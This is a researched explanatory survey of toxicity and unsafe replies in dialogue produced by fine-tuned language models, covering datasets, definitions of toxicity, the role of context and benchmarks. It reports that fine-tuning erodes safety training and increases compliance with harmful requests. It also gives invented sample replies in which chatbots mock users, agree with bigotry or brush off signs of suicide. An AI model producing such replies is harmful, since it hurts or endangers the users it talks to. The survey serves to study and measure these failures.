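# Toxicity in dialogue-style text produced by fine-tuned language models

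## What does fine-tuning on dialogue involve, and what counts as toxic text?

Toxicity in dialogue-style text means abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning language in a conversation, judged in the context of earlier messages. Language models, the software behind chatbots, sometimes produce it. Microsoft released a Twitter bot named Tay in 2016 and quickly withdrew it after a backlash against its racist comments (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021, *On the Safety of Conversational Models*). Developers now train models to avoid such output, but many organisations train these models further on their own conversations, such as support chats or dialogues with summaries. This extra training can bring back abusive or dangerous replies, sometimes even when the data contain nothing offensive.

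### Pretraining, safety training, fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. That text contains insults as well as encyclopaedia articles, and a pretrained model can continue either kind of text.

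Safety training comes afterwards, usually together with training to follow instructions. The developer first trains the model on examples of good replies, including refusals. The developer then trains it on comparisons between replies to make the better one more probable, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pretrained version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, while the safety-trained version gave none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. The safety-trained Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, which suggests that the learned behaviour may be narrow.

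Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular use. Each example has an input x and a target y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The training program computes a loss:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each target token, given the input and the preceding target tokens. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, averaged over a batch of examples. The formula has no term for safety, so if the target is an insult, the loss falls as the insult becomes more probable. Nor does the loss penalise a model trained on dull summaries for losing its ability to refuse.

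Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular alternative that needs less. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) writes the correction to a weight matrix W as ABᵀ, the product of two thin matrices, and the model then computes with W + ABᵀ. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting Hsu and colleagues used, A and B have eight columns each and together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. LoRA can still weaken a model's safety training, even though the original weights stay fixed, because every reply depends on the sum W + ABᵀ.

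### How a conversation becomes training data

For a chatbot, the input is the preceding turns, called the context, and the target is the next turn, the reply. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) defines the context as the last k turns and the response as turn k + 1. For dialogue summarisation, the input is the whole conversation and the target is a short third-person summary.

In an invented exchange of four messages, Maya tells Tom that her bus never came and she will be late for the film. Tom answers, "You're useless." Maya writes that she is getting a taxi, and Tom promises to keep her a seat. A developer who wants a chatbot that writes like Tom would split this exchange into two training examples, one for each of Tom's replies, while a developer who wants a summariser would use the whole exchange as one example.

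| Training example | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, first pair | Maya's message about the bus | "You're useless." |
| Chatbot, second pair | The first three messages | Tom's promise to keep a seat |
| Summariser | An instruction to summarise, then all four messages | "Maya's bus did not come, so she is taking a taxi. Tom will keep her a seat." |

The insult is a target in the chatbot data, so training makes the model more likely to give it as a reply to someone who is having a bad evening. In the summariser's data, the insult is only part of the input. PyTorch's *samsum_dataset*, a ready-made loader for summarisation data, masks the prompt by default, so the tokens of the conversation add nothing to the loss. If a developer turns masking off, the model also trains on predicting the conversation, including the insult. Even masked text has some influence, because the model's prediction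 of the summary depends on it.

### SAMSum and DialogSum

Two public datasets supply much of the dialogue-and-summary data in this field. *SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019) describes one of them, built at Samsung's research institute in Poland. The dataset holds 16,369 messenger-style chats, split into 14,732 for training, 818 for validation and 819 for testing. Linguists fluent in English invented the chats, one author per chat, and imitated their own everyday messages, with slang, emoticons and typos. The chats run from 3 to 30 messages, and about three quarters have two speakers. In a typical one, a couple arrange to meet their wedding planner at a restaurant and joke about a past accident with spaghetti. Language experts then wrote one summary per chat, which had to be rather short, extract the important information, name the speakers and use the third person.

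Gliwa and colleagues say that the corpus contains no sensitive data, which they infer from how the linguists wrote it. Their cleaning dealt with formatting and misspelt names, not offensive wording. The topics include politics and gossip about friends, so a little rudeness would not be surprising. Still, few chat datasets are less like text scraped from a forum.

*DialogSum* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is more formal. It contains 13,460 dialogues, with 12,460 for training and 500 each for validation and testing. The dialogues come from teaching material, although the paper describes them as real-life scenarios. 58% are from a collection taken from websites for practising spoken English, and the rest are from English listening exams and one more practice site. They cover work, shopping, travel, medication and business deals, and average 131 tokens, against 94 in SAMSum. Annotators kept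 each summary to at most a fifth of the dialogue's length and wrote in formal language from an observer's perspective, using numbered person tags for unnamed speakers. They also had to state important emotions and clear intentions, so a DialogSum summary of Maya's evening might well record that Tom was annoyed.

SAMSum became a common test case in research on safe fine-tuning, probably largely because it was convenient. The quick-start notebook in *llama recipes*, the example code for Meta's Llama models, fine-tunes Llama 2 on SAMSum using a single 24 GB graphics card. PyTorch's loader copies its prompt template from the same code. Researchers who wanted to know what happens when an ordinary developer follows the instructions therefore had a dataset readily available.

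SAMSum also suits studies of safe fine-tuning, which have to show that the model stays safe and still learns the task, because its reference summaries make the learning easy to score. The usual score is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with the reference. *GradShield* (2026) reports ROUGE on SAMSum alongside two safety measures, and *ASCENT* (2026) uses SAMSum as one of four tasks, together with news classification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classes SAMSum as plainly benign data, so hateful or criminal content is unlikely to explain why a model becomes less safe after training on it.

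ROUGE is a weak measure of summary quality, though. Gliwa and colleagues asked linguists to rate model summaries from −1 to 1. Summaries of chats averaged about −0.5 and summaries of news articles 0.18, although the chat summaries had higher ROUGE scores. Today's models write far better than those 2019 models, but "usefulness preserved" in a paper on safe fine-tuning often means only that the ROUGE score didn't drop much.

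### Three definitions of toxic text

Researchers mostly measure toxicity with classifiers, which are models that label or score text, and each classifier comes with a definition of toxicity. Perspective API, a service that scores online comments, comes from comment moderation. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The service closes at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

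A second popular tool is a classifier built on the RoBERTa language model and trained on data from Dynabench, a platform where people write examples meant to fool a model. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) created the data in *Learning from the Worst* to detect hate, which they define as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics" such as religion, ethnic origin or gender. Because the label depends on the target, annotators could make a hateful entry non-hateful by replacing "black people" with "the local council" and leaving the abuse unchanged. Some groups were out of scope, including men, white people and heterosexuals.

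Work on chatbots tends to judge toxicity in the context of the conversation. Cheruvu and colleagues count a chatbot as toxic if its responses, given the last few turns, could harm or distress a user.

Tom's "You're useless" is enough to separate the three.

| Definition | What it asks | Label for "You're useless" |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Is the comment rude enough to drive someone away? | Toxic |
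| Vidgen and colleagues | Does it abuse people for belonging to a group? | Not hate |
| Cheruvu and colleagues | Could it hurt this user, given the last few turns? | Toxic if Maya is stranded and upset; harmless if she has just asked for a rude line for a play |

These labels follow from the wording of the definitions, but a trained classifier can flag text that its definition excludes or miss text that it covers. Context can also make harmless words toxic. Sun and colleagues point out that "I think so" is innocent on its own but unsafe as a reply to a racist claim, and a classifier could not detect this from those three words alone.

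The meaning of a published toxicity figure depends on how toxicity is defined. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the Dynabench classifier and count a reply as toxic when its score exceeds 0.5. A chatbot that called every user useless could have a toxicity rate near zero on that test if the classifier kept to its definition.

### Toxic text and harmful compliance

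Rude wording and dangerous help are different failures. Harmful compliance means carrying out a harmful request that the model should have refused, whatever the tone. One of the requests that Qi and colleagues use as an illustration asks for detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house. A courteous, well-organised set of instructions would be harmful compliance without a toxic word in it. For toxic text without harmful compliance, Sun and colleagues supply a bot that tells its user, "You're just being a real dummy." Nobody had asked that bot for anything harmful. (A reply can also endanger a user while being neither, for instance by missing signs of distress.)

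Toxic wording and harmful compliance are also measured differently. A toxicity classifier scores wording and would probably give a polite guide to burglary a low score, so a low toxicity rate is not evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. Studies of harmful compliance instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. A rise in this rate is not evidence that the model has become more abusive. The studies also differ in how they decide whether a model complied. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each answer, while Hsu and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as compliance. Under the second method, a model that answered a request for a burglary guide with only "You're useless" would be counted as having complied.

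### Two routes to unsafe replies

Fine-tuning can lead a model to produce unsafe content because the model learns it from the new data. Tom's insult was a target, so training made it more probable, and scraped forum threads contain many such targets. Cheruvu and colleagues note that this can happen without an attacker, using Reddit as their example. They also cite earlier work in which making about 1% of the training samples toxic was enough to make a chatbot toxic.

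Fine-tuning can also weaken earlier safety training, even when the data contain nothing toxic. Hawkins and colleagues measured toxicity in several small open models at each stage of training. Google's Gemma-2-2B gave toxic output on 6.6% of test prompts after pretraining and on 0.6% after Google's own tuning. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune it on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content, and the rate rose to 6.0%. That looks like simple forgetting of the earlier tuning. The older Gemma-2B is harder to explain, because its rate went from 5.0% to 1.1% and then to 8.8%, well above where it started. Five of the six models fine-tuned on Dolly became more toxic, while Llama-2-7B showed no credible change. These models are small and now old, so the exact rates may not carry over to current ones.

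The same erosion makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Springer and colleagues had a judge model rate answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful), and the average rose after fine-tuning on every dataset they tried, including SAMSum. Both routes can operate in a single training run. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), training Llama 2 and Mistral models on harmless arithmetic, sentiment and code data raised attack success rates, and mixing in harmful examples raised them further.

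Deleting Tom's insult from the chat log prevents the model from learning from it, but does nothing to protect the model's earlier safety training. Cheruvu and colleagues designed their defence to target toxicity learned from the fine-tuning data, and they list preserving the base model's safety as a non-goal.

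## Which kinds of unsafe content appear in dialogue, and why does context matter?

Tom's "You're useless" is easy to recognise as unsafe because the words are rude in any context. But many unsafe replies contain no rude words, and a reader can recognise them only by looking at the message they answer. Sun and colleagues call this context-sensitive unsafety. They sorted it into six classes and built a dataset, DiaSafety, in which every unsafe reply looks safe on its own.

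### Six kinds of unsafe reply

Suppose Maya is talking to a chatbot that a developer fine-tuned on Tom's messages. Three of the six classes involve harm to Maya herself.

Offending the user includes mockery, sarcasm and cursing back. Maya writes that she has burned dinner again, and the chatbot answers, "What a surprise."

Ignoring a risk means missing signs that the user's mental or physical health is in danger. For example, a user might write that she has not slept for four days and no longer sees the point of anything, and the chatbot might answer, "Everyone has weeks like that." The instructions to annotators put playing down a user's despair in the same class as encouraging self-harm, so a reply can be unsafe just because it treats the user's distress too lightly.

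Unauthorised expertise means giving professional advice without the qualifications, and Sun and colleagues looked mainly at medical advice. If a user asks whether she can take two cold remedies together and the chatbot answers, "Yes, just have them with food," the reply is unsafe by their definition even if it is correct. This category is now dated because people routinely ask general-purpose chatbots about their health.

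The remaining classes involve harm to people outside the conversation. One is agreeing with a toxic statement, as when Maya writes that the new neighbours are foreigners and nobody in the street should speak to them, and the chatbot answers, "I completely agree." A biased opinion is a negative view of someone's gender, race or religion, such as the reply "Hope you're insured" when Maya mentions that her new driving instructor is a woman. Continuing a sensitive topic means taking sides on something controversial, such as answering "I can't stand him" when Maya asks what the chatbot thinks of the prime minister.

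### How Sun and colleagues built DiaSafety

DiaSafety contains 11,492 pairs of a context and a reply. Most come from Reddit, where the researchers searched for keywords likely to turn up unsafe exchanges and skipped casual forums such as those for music and food. Others come from existing datasets. A collection of medical consultations supplied candidate examples of unauthorised expertise, because an answer that is proper in a consultation counts as unsafe when a general chatbot gives it. The rest pair provocative prompts with replies from two chatbots, DialoGPT and Blenderbot.

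The researchers then kept only the replies that looked safe on their own. They discarded any that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. Crowdworkers read the remaining replies without context, and the researchers dropped those that still seemed unsafe. Crowdworkers then judged each reply again, this time with the preceding message. Three workers judged each pair, and two votes decided the label. For the category of offending the user, workers imagined themselves as the user and said whether the reply would offend them.

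For two classes, classifiers assigned most of the labels, one for medical advice and the other for expressions of agreement. The researchers checked 200 of these automatic labels against human judgements.

| Class | Safe pairs | Unsafe pairs | Source of the labels | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | 643 | 878 | Crowdworkers | κ = 0.50 |
| Ignoring a risk | 1,000 | 940 | Crowdworkers | κ = 0.24 |
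| Unauthorised expertise | 1,674 | 937 | Classifier | 92% correct |
| Agreeing with a toxic statement | 1,765 | 1,445 | Classifier | 93% correct |
| Biased opinion | 1,229 | 981 | Crowdworkers | κ = 0.36 |

κ (kappa) measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for ignoring a risk, which is also where a wrong label could matter most. Sun and colleagues included no data for the sixth class, sensitive topics, because regions, cultures and individuals differ too much over what is sensitive.

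About 45% of the pairs are unsafe, but that share depends on how hard the researchers looked for unsafe examples, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots fail. The dataset is better evidence that context helps identify unsafe content. The researchers trained a classifier on it with and without the preceding message and compared F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Removing the context lowered F1 from 84.0 to 70.6. The largest fall was for offending the user, from 85.2 to 63.0. The score for unauthorised expertise hardly changed, probably because medical words make it recognisable without context.

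### Three failures in SafetyKit

A slightly earlier scheme sorts failures by the part the chatbot plays. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three effects. *SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a set of tools for testing chatbots, keeps the same three. In the instigator effect, the system starts the abuse, as Microsoft's Tay did. In the yea-sayer effect, it agrees with a user's harmful statement or otherwise answers it badly. In the impostor effect, it gives unsafe advice in a situation that calls for an expert, such as a medical emergency.

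*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) lists DiaSafety as work that this scheme inspired, but their categories only partly match. Agreeing with a toxic statement is yea-saying. Unauthorised expertise is close to the impostor effect, although Dinan and colleagues object only to inappropriate advice. Ignoring a risk fits partly under yea-saying and partly under the impostor effect, because Dinan and colleagues list self-harm among the situations where the impostor effect is dangerous and also warn that a chatbot might agree with a user who talks about it. The instigator effect mostly covers openly abusive text, which DiaSafety deliberately excludes, but it would also cover "Hope you're insured", because Maya had written nothing harmful. The scheme does not cover sensitive topics.

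The three effects may need different remedies. Dinan and colleagues think that better data and modelling could reduce the instigator effect, while the other two require a system that recognises a dangerous situation. They cite a 2018 experiment in which a chatbot trained on filtered conversations wrote less offensive text but still responded badly to abusive users. This problem matters in practice because, by one estimate they cite, 5% to 30% of users' messages to chatbots are abusive.

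Their example of the impostor effect comes from a test of Apple's assistant Siri. A participant said they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Confirming an alarm is harmless out of context, but the study listed death as the potential harm in this case.

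### The same reply to different messages

"I completely agree" has no fixed meaning, so its safety depends on the message before it.

| Maya's message | What "I completely agree" amounts to |
|---|---|
| The film was half an hour too long. | Small talk |
| That joke about immigrants was cruel. | Support for an objection to abuse |
| People from that estate are all thieves. | Agreement with a toxic statement |
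| Everyone would be better off without me. | Ignoring a risk, in the worst way |
| I should stop taking my heart tablets, they make me tired. | Unauthorised expertise |

A classifier that reads only the reply has to give all five cases the same score, so it either misses the three unsafe ones or wrongly flags the two safe ones.

Context can also show that a reply that looks toxic is harmless. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example "Keep the hell out". The previous post asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie", but a moderator who saw only the reply would probably take it for abuse.

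### How often context changes the label

Such examples are easy to invent but might be rare, so to find out, several groups of researchers had people label the same messages with and without the preceding ones. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had the same pool of workers label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart. Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 news-site comments that earlier raters had labelled without context and showed them to new raters with the previous post. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, used 6,846 Reddit comments and three labels: hate, counter-hate (a comment that opposes hate) and neutral.

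| Study | Text | Context | Labels that changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and discussion title | 5.2% | 9 towards toxic, 4 away |
| Menini and colleagues | Tweets | Earlier tweets in the thread | 13% | 81% away from toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | News comments | Previous post | 5.3% | Toxicity scores mostly fell |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit comments, found with hate words | Previous comment | About 38% | Mixed |

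The figure for Yu and colleagues comes from their breakdown of the labels, although they write in their summary that judgements changed for "most" comments. It is so much higher partly because they searched for comments with hate words and replies to them, and because three labels leave more room for change than two. Counter-hate was especially hard to recognise without context. Of the comments that annotators labelled counter-hate in context, 55% looked neutral without it and 19% looked like hate.

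Most random comments are harmless with or without context, and they dominate the percentages in the two studies with figures near 5%, which are the main evidence that context rarely matters. In the Wikipedia sample, annotators without context called only 11 of the 250 comments toxic, fewer than the 13 whose labels changed with context. Annotators who saw the context found 16 toxic comments, 9 of which had been labeled harmless without it. That is a large loss for someone who wants to find the toxic messages in a chat log, although the counts are too small to give a reliable rate.

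Some of the changes have nothing to do with context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected three judgements per comment from each group, and two groups of three people would sometimes disagree even if they saw the same thing. For *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), one author read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed and judged that the context was necessary in 55%. In 31%, annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and the remaining 14% were unclear either way. By this count, the label depended on context for about 590 tweets, or 7% of the dataset. This estimate rests on one reader's judgement, but it seems more sensible than 13%.

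Xenos and colleagues also report that the toxicity score, the share of raters who called a post toxic, changed for 33.9% of posts. Some small differences were bound to appear because the two groups had different numbers of raters per post, so the 5.3% is the better figure to compare with the other studies.

It is less clear whether context makes text look more or less toxic. It made the Wikipedia comments look more toxic and the tweets and news comments less so. Xenos and colleagues call their result consistent with the 2020 one, but the earlier data showed the opposite change. Swearing probably explains much of the difference. Friends on Twitter swear at each other without meaning harm, which becomes obvious once an annotator reads the thread. Menini and colleagues found that the association between profanity and an "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it, on a scale where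 1 means that the two always go together. Wikipedia editors who dislike each other may be more likely to write something like "Great argument!", which sounds nasty only in context.

Annotators labeled fewer tweets abusive when they had more context to read, with 12% labeled abusive when there was one earlier tweet and 6% when there were more than five. Part of this gap arose because tweets in long threads looked less abusive even in isolation (14% against 20%). But reading the context also had a stronger effect in long threads, where it removed 56% of the abusive labels, compared with 42% when there was one earlier tweet.

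More recent datasets suggest that no single correction for missing context would work. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a harmful and a benign conversation around posts about different social groups. Adding these conversations made annotators more likely to call posts about Muslims, women and Black people toxic, and less likely to do so for the other groups, such as Asian and Jewish people. Because the researchers asked for both harmful and benign contexts, their data show that context can change toxicity judgments, but not how often it does so in real conversations.

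Context narrows down what a message could mean, but there may still be more than one correct label. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label just under 3,000 Reddit comments with the surrounding thread visible, and found that many of the disagreements were between defensible readings of the same comment.

### Long conversations and friendly personas

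DiaSafety has only one message of context per reply, and Sun and colleagues expect longer context to make more of a difference. Suppose Maya mentions that she has been skipping meals for a week, and ten messages later she asks for a very low-calorie dinner. A recipe would be a normal answer to her last message alone, but it is a bad answer given what she said earlier. Cheruvu and colleagues define toxicity by the last few turns, so the recipe's label could depend on how many turns are counted.

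Another concern is drift, where a conversation becomes less safe as it goes on. Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, which can make drift appear where there is none. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared model labels with crowdworkers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowdworkers' labels, but rose by 0.93 points per level according to those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Over eight levels, these rates amount to a fall of about one point and a rise of more than seven.

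The word "you" caused most of the false rise in toxicity that Haiku reported deeper in threads. Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without the word and 51% of those that used it at least four times, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. People deep in a thread are usually addressing someone, so they use more second-person words. When the researchers rewrote "you" in the third person, two thirds of the false rise disappeared. Showing Haiku the preceding comment made the false rise larger.

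Haiku did not have this problem with a set of chatbot dialogues, so the finding does not discredit every test in which one model grades another. It matters more to developers who use a model to screen forum threads for training data, because the model could rate the longest threads as worse than they are.

People and models also responded differently to context. Yue and Vance calculated how much more often toxic comments received toxic replies than harmless comments did. This ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when human raters could see the preceding comment, but it fell for every language model in the study. A model given the context therefore may not use it as a person would.

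A chatbot's persona affects which failures appear. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which adopting personas from more diverse and historically marginalised groups could reduce harmful replies. Sun and colleagues gave three families of chatbots provocative messages from DiaSafety and used classifiers to judge ten replies to each message. Blenderbot, whose developers had trained it to be empathetic, seldom offended the user. The medium-sized version did so in 4.5% of its replies, compared with 18.2% for the medium-sized DialoGPT. But in the class of replies tested for agreement with toxic statements, it agreed 45.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight models tested. Sun and colleagues suspect that its empathy training was responsible. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest DialoGPT agreed more often than the largest Blenderbot. These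 chatbots date from around 2020, so their rates can't be used to predict those of current chatbots.

Emotional support is perhaps the most demanding friendly role. In *AUGESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on 100 support conversations and used it to write tens of thousands of new ones. Human raters scored a sample for unsafety from 0 to 3, and the average was 0.14, almost the same as the 0.13 for conversations between crowdworkers. The low average is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many conversations were seriously unsafe. A score of 0.14 could mean that 14% of the conversations had a slight problem, or that nearly 5% had the worst possible one.

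Even the sample conversation that Zheng and colleagues chose for their paper includes an awkward reply. A user who has moved to a new state and has no friends there says that at least someone is now around in the mornings. The model answers, "If only you were that lucky with people in general." The reply contains no insult and would pass a word filter, but a lonely person might well find it cruel.

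### Four ways to summarise an abusive chat

The DiaSafety classes fit summaries poorly because a summary does not answer a user. A summary's safety depends more on how it treats abuse in the original conversation. In a worse version of the exchange about the film, Maya writes that her bus never came. Tom answers, "You're useless," and adds that she will regret it if he misses the start. Maya writes that she is taking a taxi and asks him to stop threatening her. A model could summarise this in at least four ways.

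| Case | Summary | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | "Maya's bus did not come, so she is taking a taxi. Tom insulted and threatened her." | No |
| Abuse as the narrator's own view | "Maya is useless and has missed the bus again. She is taking a taxi." | Yes, this is toxic text |
| Threat softened or left out | "Maya's bus did not come, so she is taking a taxi. Tom hopes to see the start of the film." | Yes, it hides a danger to Maya |
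| Invented abuse | "Maya's bus did not come, and she and Tom insulted each other. She is taking a taxi." | Yes, it falsely accuses Maya |

An accurate summary of an abusive dialogue is safe even though it describes something unpleasant. It is still accurate if it quotes the insult, as in "Tom called Maya useless", but without "Tom called", the narrator is insulting Maya. Developers who score summaries with a toxicity classifier should be careful, because words like "useless" could raise the score in both versions. The easiest way to lower the score is to leave the abuse out, but that makes the summary less accurate and can hide a threat.

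Whether an omission is a failure depends partly on what the summary is for. If Tom only wants a reminder of how Maya is getting to the cinema, omitting the insult matters little. Omitting the threat is harder to defend, and for a moderator deciding whether to step in, the threat is the most important fact in the chat. SAMSum's instructions allow either choice, but omitting the threat would break DialogSum's rule about stating clear intentions.

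Invented abuse is hard to detect without the original dialogue, because a classifier given only the summary cannot distinguish a true report of an insult from a false one. It also cannot detect when a summary leaves out a threat, since the result can look like a good summary of a friendly chat.

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is little help in detecting mistakes about who did what. If the reference is "Tom called Maya useless" and the model writes "Maya called Tom useless", the version of ROUGE that counts single words gives the false accusation a perfect score, because the words are the same. The version that counts pairs of neighbouring words gives it zero, but would also give zero to a harmless rephrasing such as "Maya was insulted by Tom".

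## Which datasets and scores are used to measure toxicity in dialogue?

Researchers measure how toxic a chatbot is by sending it a set of inputs, labeling the replies with a classifier or a judge model, and turning the labels into a single number. Each step affects the result. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the same Llama model failed on 2.3% of English prompts from one test set and 4.8% from another.

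### Sentence openings

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known test set, *RealToxicityPrompts*, which contains no conversations. They took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, and picked about 25,000 from each quarter of that scale. They then cut each sentence in half. A model under test gets the first half, about 12 tokens long, and writes a continuation. The set has about 99,000 of these openings, and 22% of them are toxic.

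These sentence openings suit autocomplete, one of the applications Gehman and colleagues had in mind, better than they suit chatbots. Users seldom send a chatbot half of someone else's sentence, and a chatbot that gets one may comment on it instead of finishing it.

Two successors cover other languages. One is *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which contains 425,000 openings in 17 languages. These are much longer, about 400 tokens on average, because the researchers split whole web documents instead of sentences. Nine of the languages had too little toxic text, so the researchers added translations, which make up 17% of the set. Perspective API again supplied the labels. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so the label of a typical English opening in this set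 is probably based on its first third.

RTP-LX is much smaller, with about 1,100 prompts in each of 28 languages, but de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) made it with more care. Professional translators adapted 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and could swap American references for local ones, so George Washington became Toussaint Louverture in Haitian French. Every language except English also has 50 to 100 prompts that are hard to translate and could lead to answers that offend native speakers. In Thailand, where criticism of the monarchy can have legal consequences, even "What is the role of a monarch in a country?" is a sensitive prompt. People labelled all the prompts in eight categories, including insults, self-harm and microaggressions. Their labels cover only the prompts and a set of stored completions, so testing a new model still requires a classifier for its replies.

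### Chats, Reddit posts and user messages

Bot-Adversarial Dialogue comes closer to real conversation. It contains chats in which crowdworkers tried to get a chatbot to write something toxic. A researcher can give a new model the same contexts and label its replies for toxicity. Because the crowdworkers were provoking the chatbot, the share of replies labeled toxic is a poor estimate of how often a customer service chatbot would insult an ordinary customer.

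CADD, the Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset, contains English Reddit posts and comments labeled for several types of abuse. Cheruvu and colleagues treat each post as the context and its first comment as the reply. This only approximates a chat, since people on Reddit write for an audience of strangers. They pooled these pairs with Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and the part of DiaSafety that covers offending the user, then drew 15,000 toxic pairs, using most for training and the rest for validation and testing. Because the training and test pairs come from the same pool, a chatbot that had learned some other kind of abuse might do well on their test.

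ToxicChat (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a sample of 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demo of the open model Vicuna over two weeks in 2023. Of these messages, 7.1% were labelled toxic and 1.75% were labelled jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Four researchers labelled the messages, but to save time they accepted 4,668 as harmless because they had low Perspective scores. From a trial, they estimated that this shortcut missed one in 48 toxic messages. The similarly named ToxiChat is an older set of Reddit threads with chatbot replies.

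ToxicChat has labels only for users' messages, not Vicuna's replies, so it is mainly a test for classifiers, although a developer could send the same messages to a fine-tuned model and label its replies. More than 99% of the messages are in English, and each is the first in its conversation, so developers can't use the set to test whether a chatbot becomes more toxic over a long exchange.

### Harmful requests

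Separate test sets measure whether models comply with harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 requests and HEx-PHI has 330. Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI for the figures on Llama-2 and Gemma in the first section. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from insults and threats to terrorism, fraud and unqualified medical advice. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) chose SORRY-Bench for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* because it is recent and broad. It also includes an evaluator, a Mistral model that its developers trained on 2,640 human-labelled replies.

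| Test set | Material | Labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 99,000 English sentence openings | Perspective API scores | No dialogue |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 425,000 openings in 17 languages | Perspective API scores | Labels may ignore most of a long opening |
| RTP-LX | About 1,100 prompts in each of 28 languages | Human, eight categories | Mostly adapted from English-language web text |
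| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | Chats between crowdworkers and chatbots | Toxic or not | Users provoke the chatbot on purpose |
| CADD | Reddit posts and comments | Several types of abuse | Public comments stand in for chat |
| ToxicChat | 10,166 messages to Vicuna | Toxic or not, jailbreak or not | No labels for replies |
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests | Every request is harmful | No earlier turns |
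| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful requests | Every request is harmful | Too small to detect small changes |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests | 44 categories | Only ten requests per category |

Most of these sets are still in use. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* reports results on both multilingual sets. Cheruvu and colleagues used Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and CADD in work published in June 2026, and Springer and colleagues used AdvBench in February 2026. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the original method, in which GPT-2 continues openings from RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective API scores the results. Newer collections tend to include older ones. For example, SORRY-Bench combines and extends ten earlier benchmarks.

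Perspective API is about to close, so researchers will have to change their scoring method sooner than their prompts. The service's scores were already unstable because Google retrained the underlying model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which a later version reclassified about 10,000 openings in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic, reducing the number of toxic openings by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public leaderboard.

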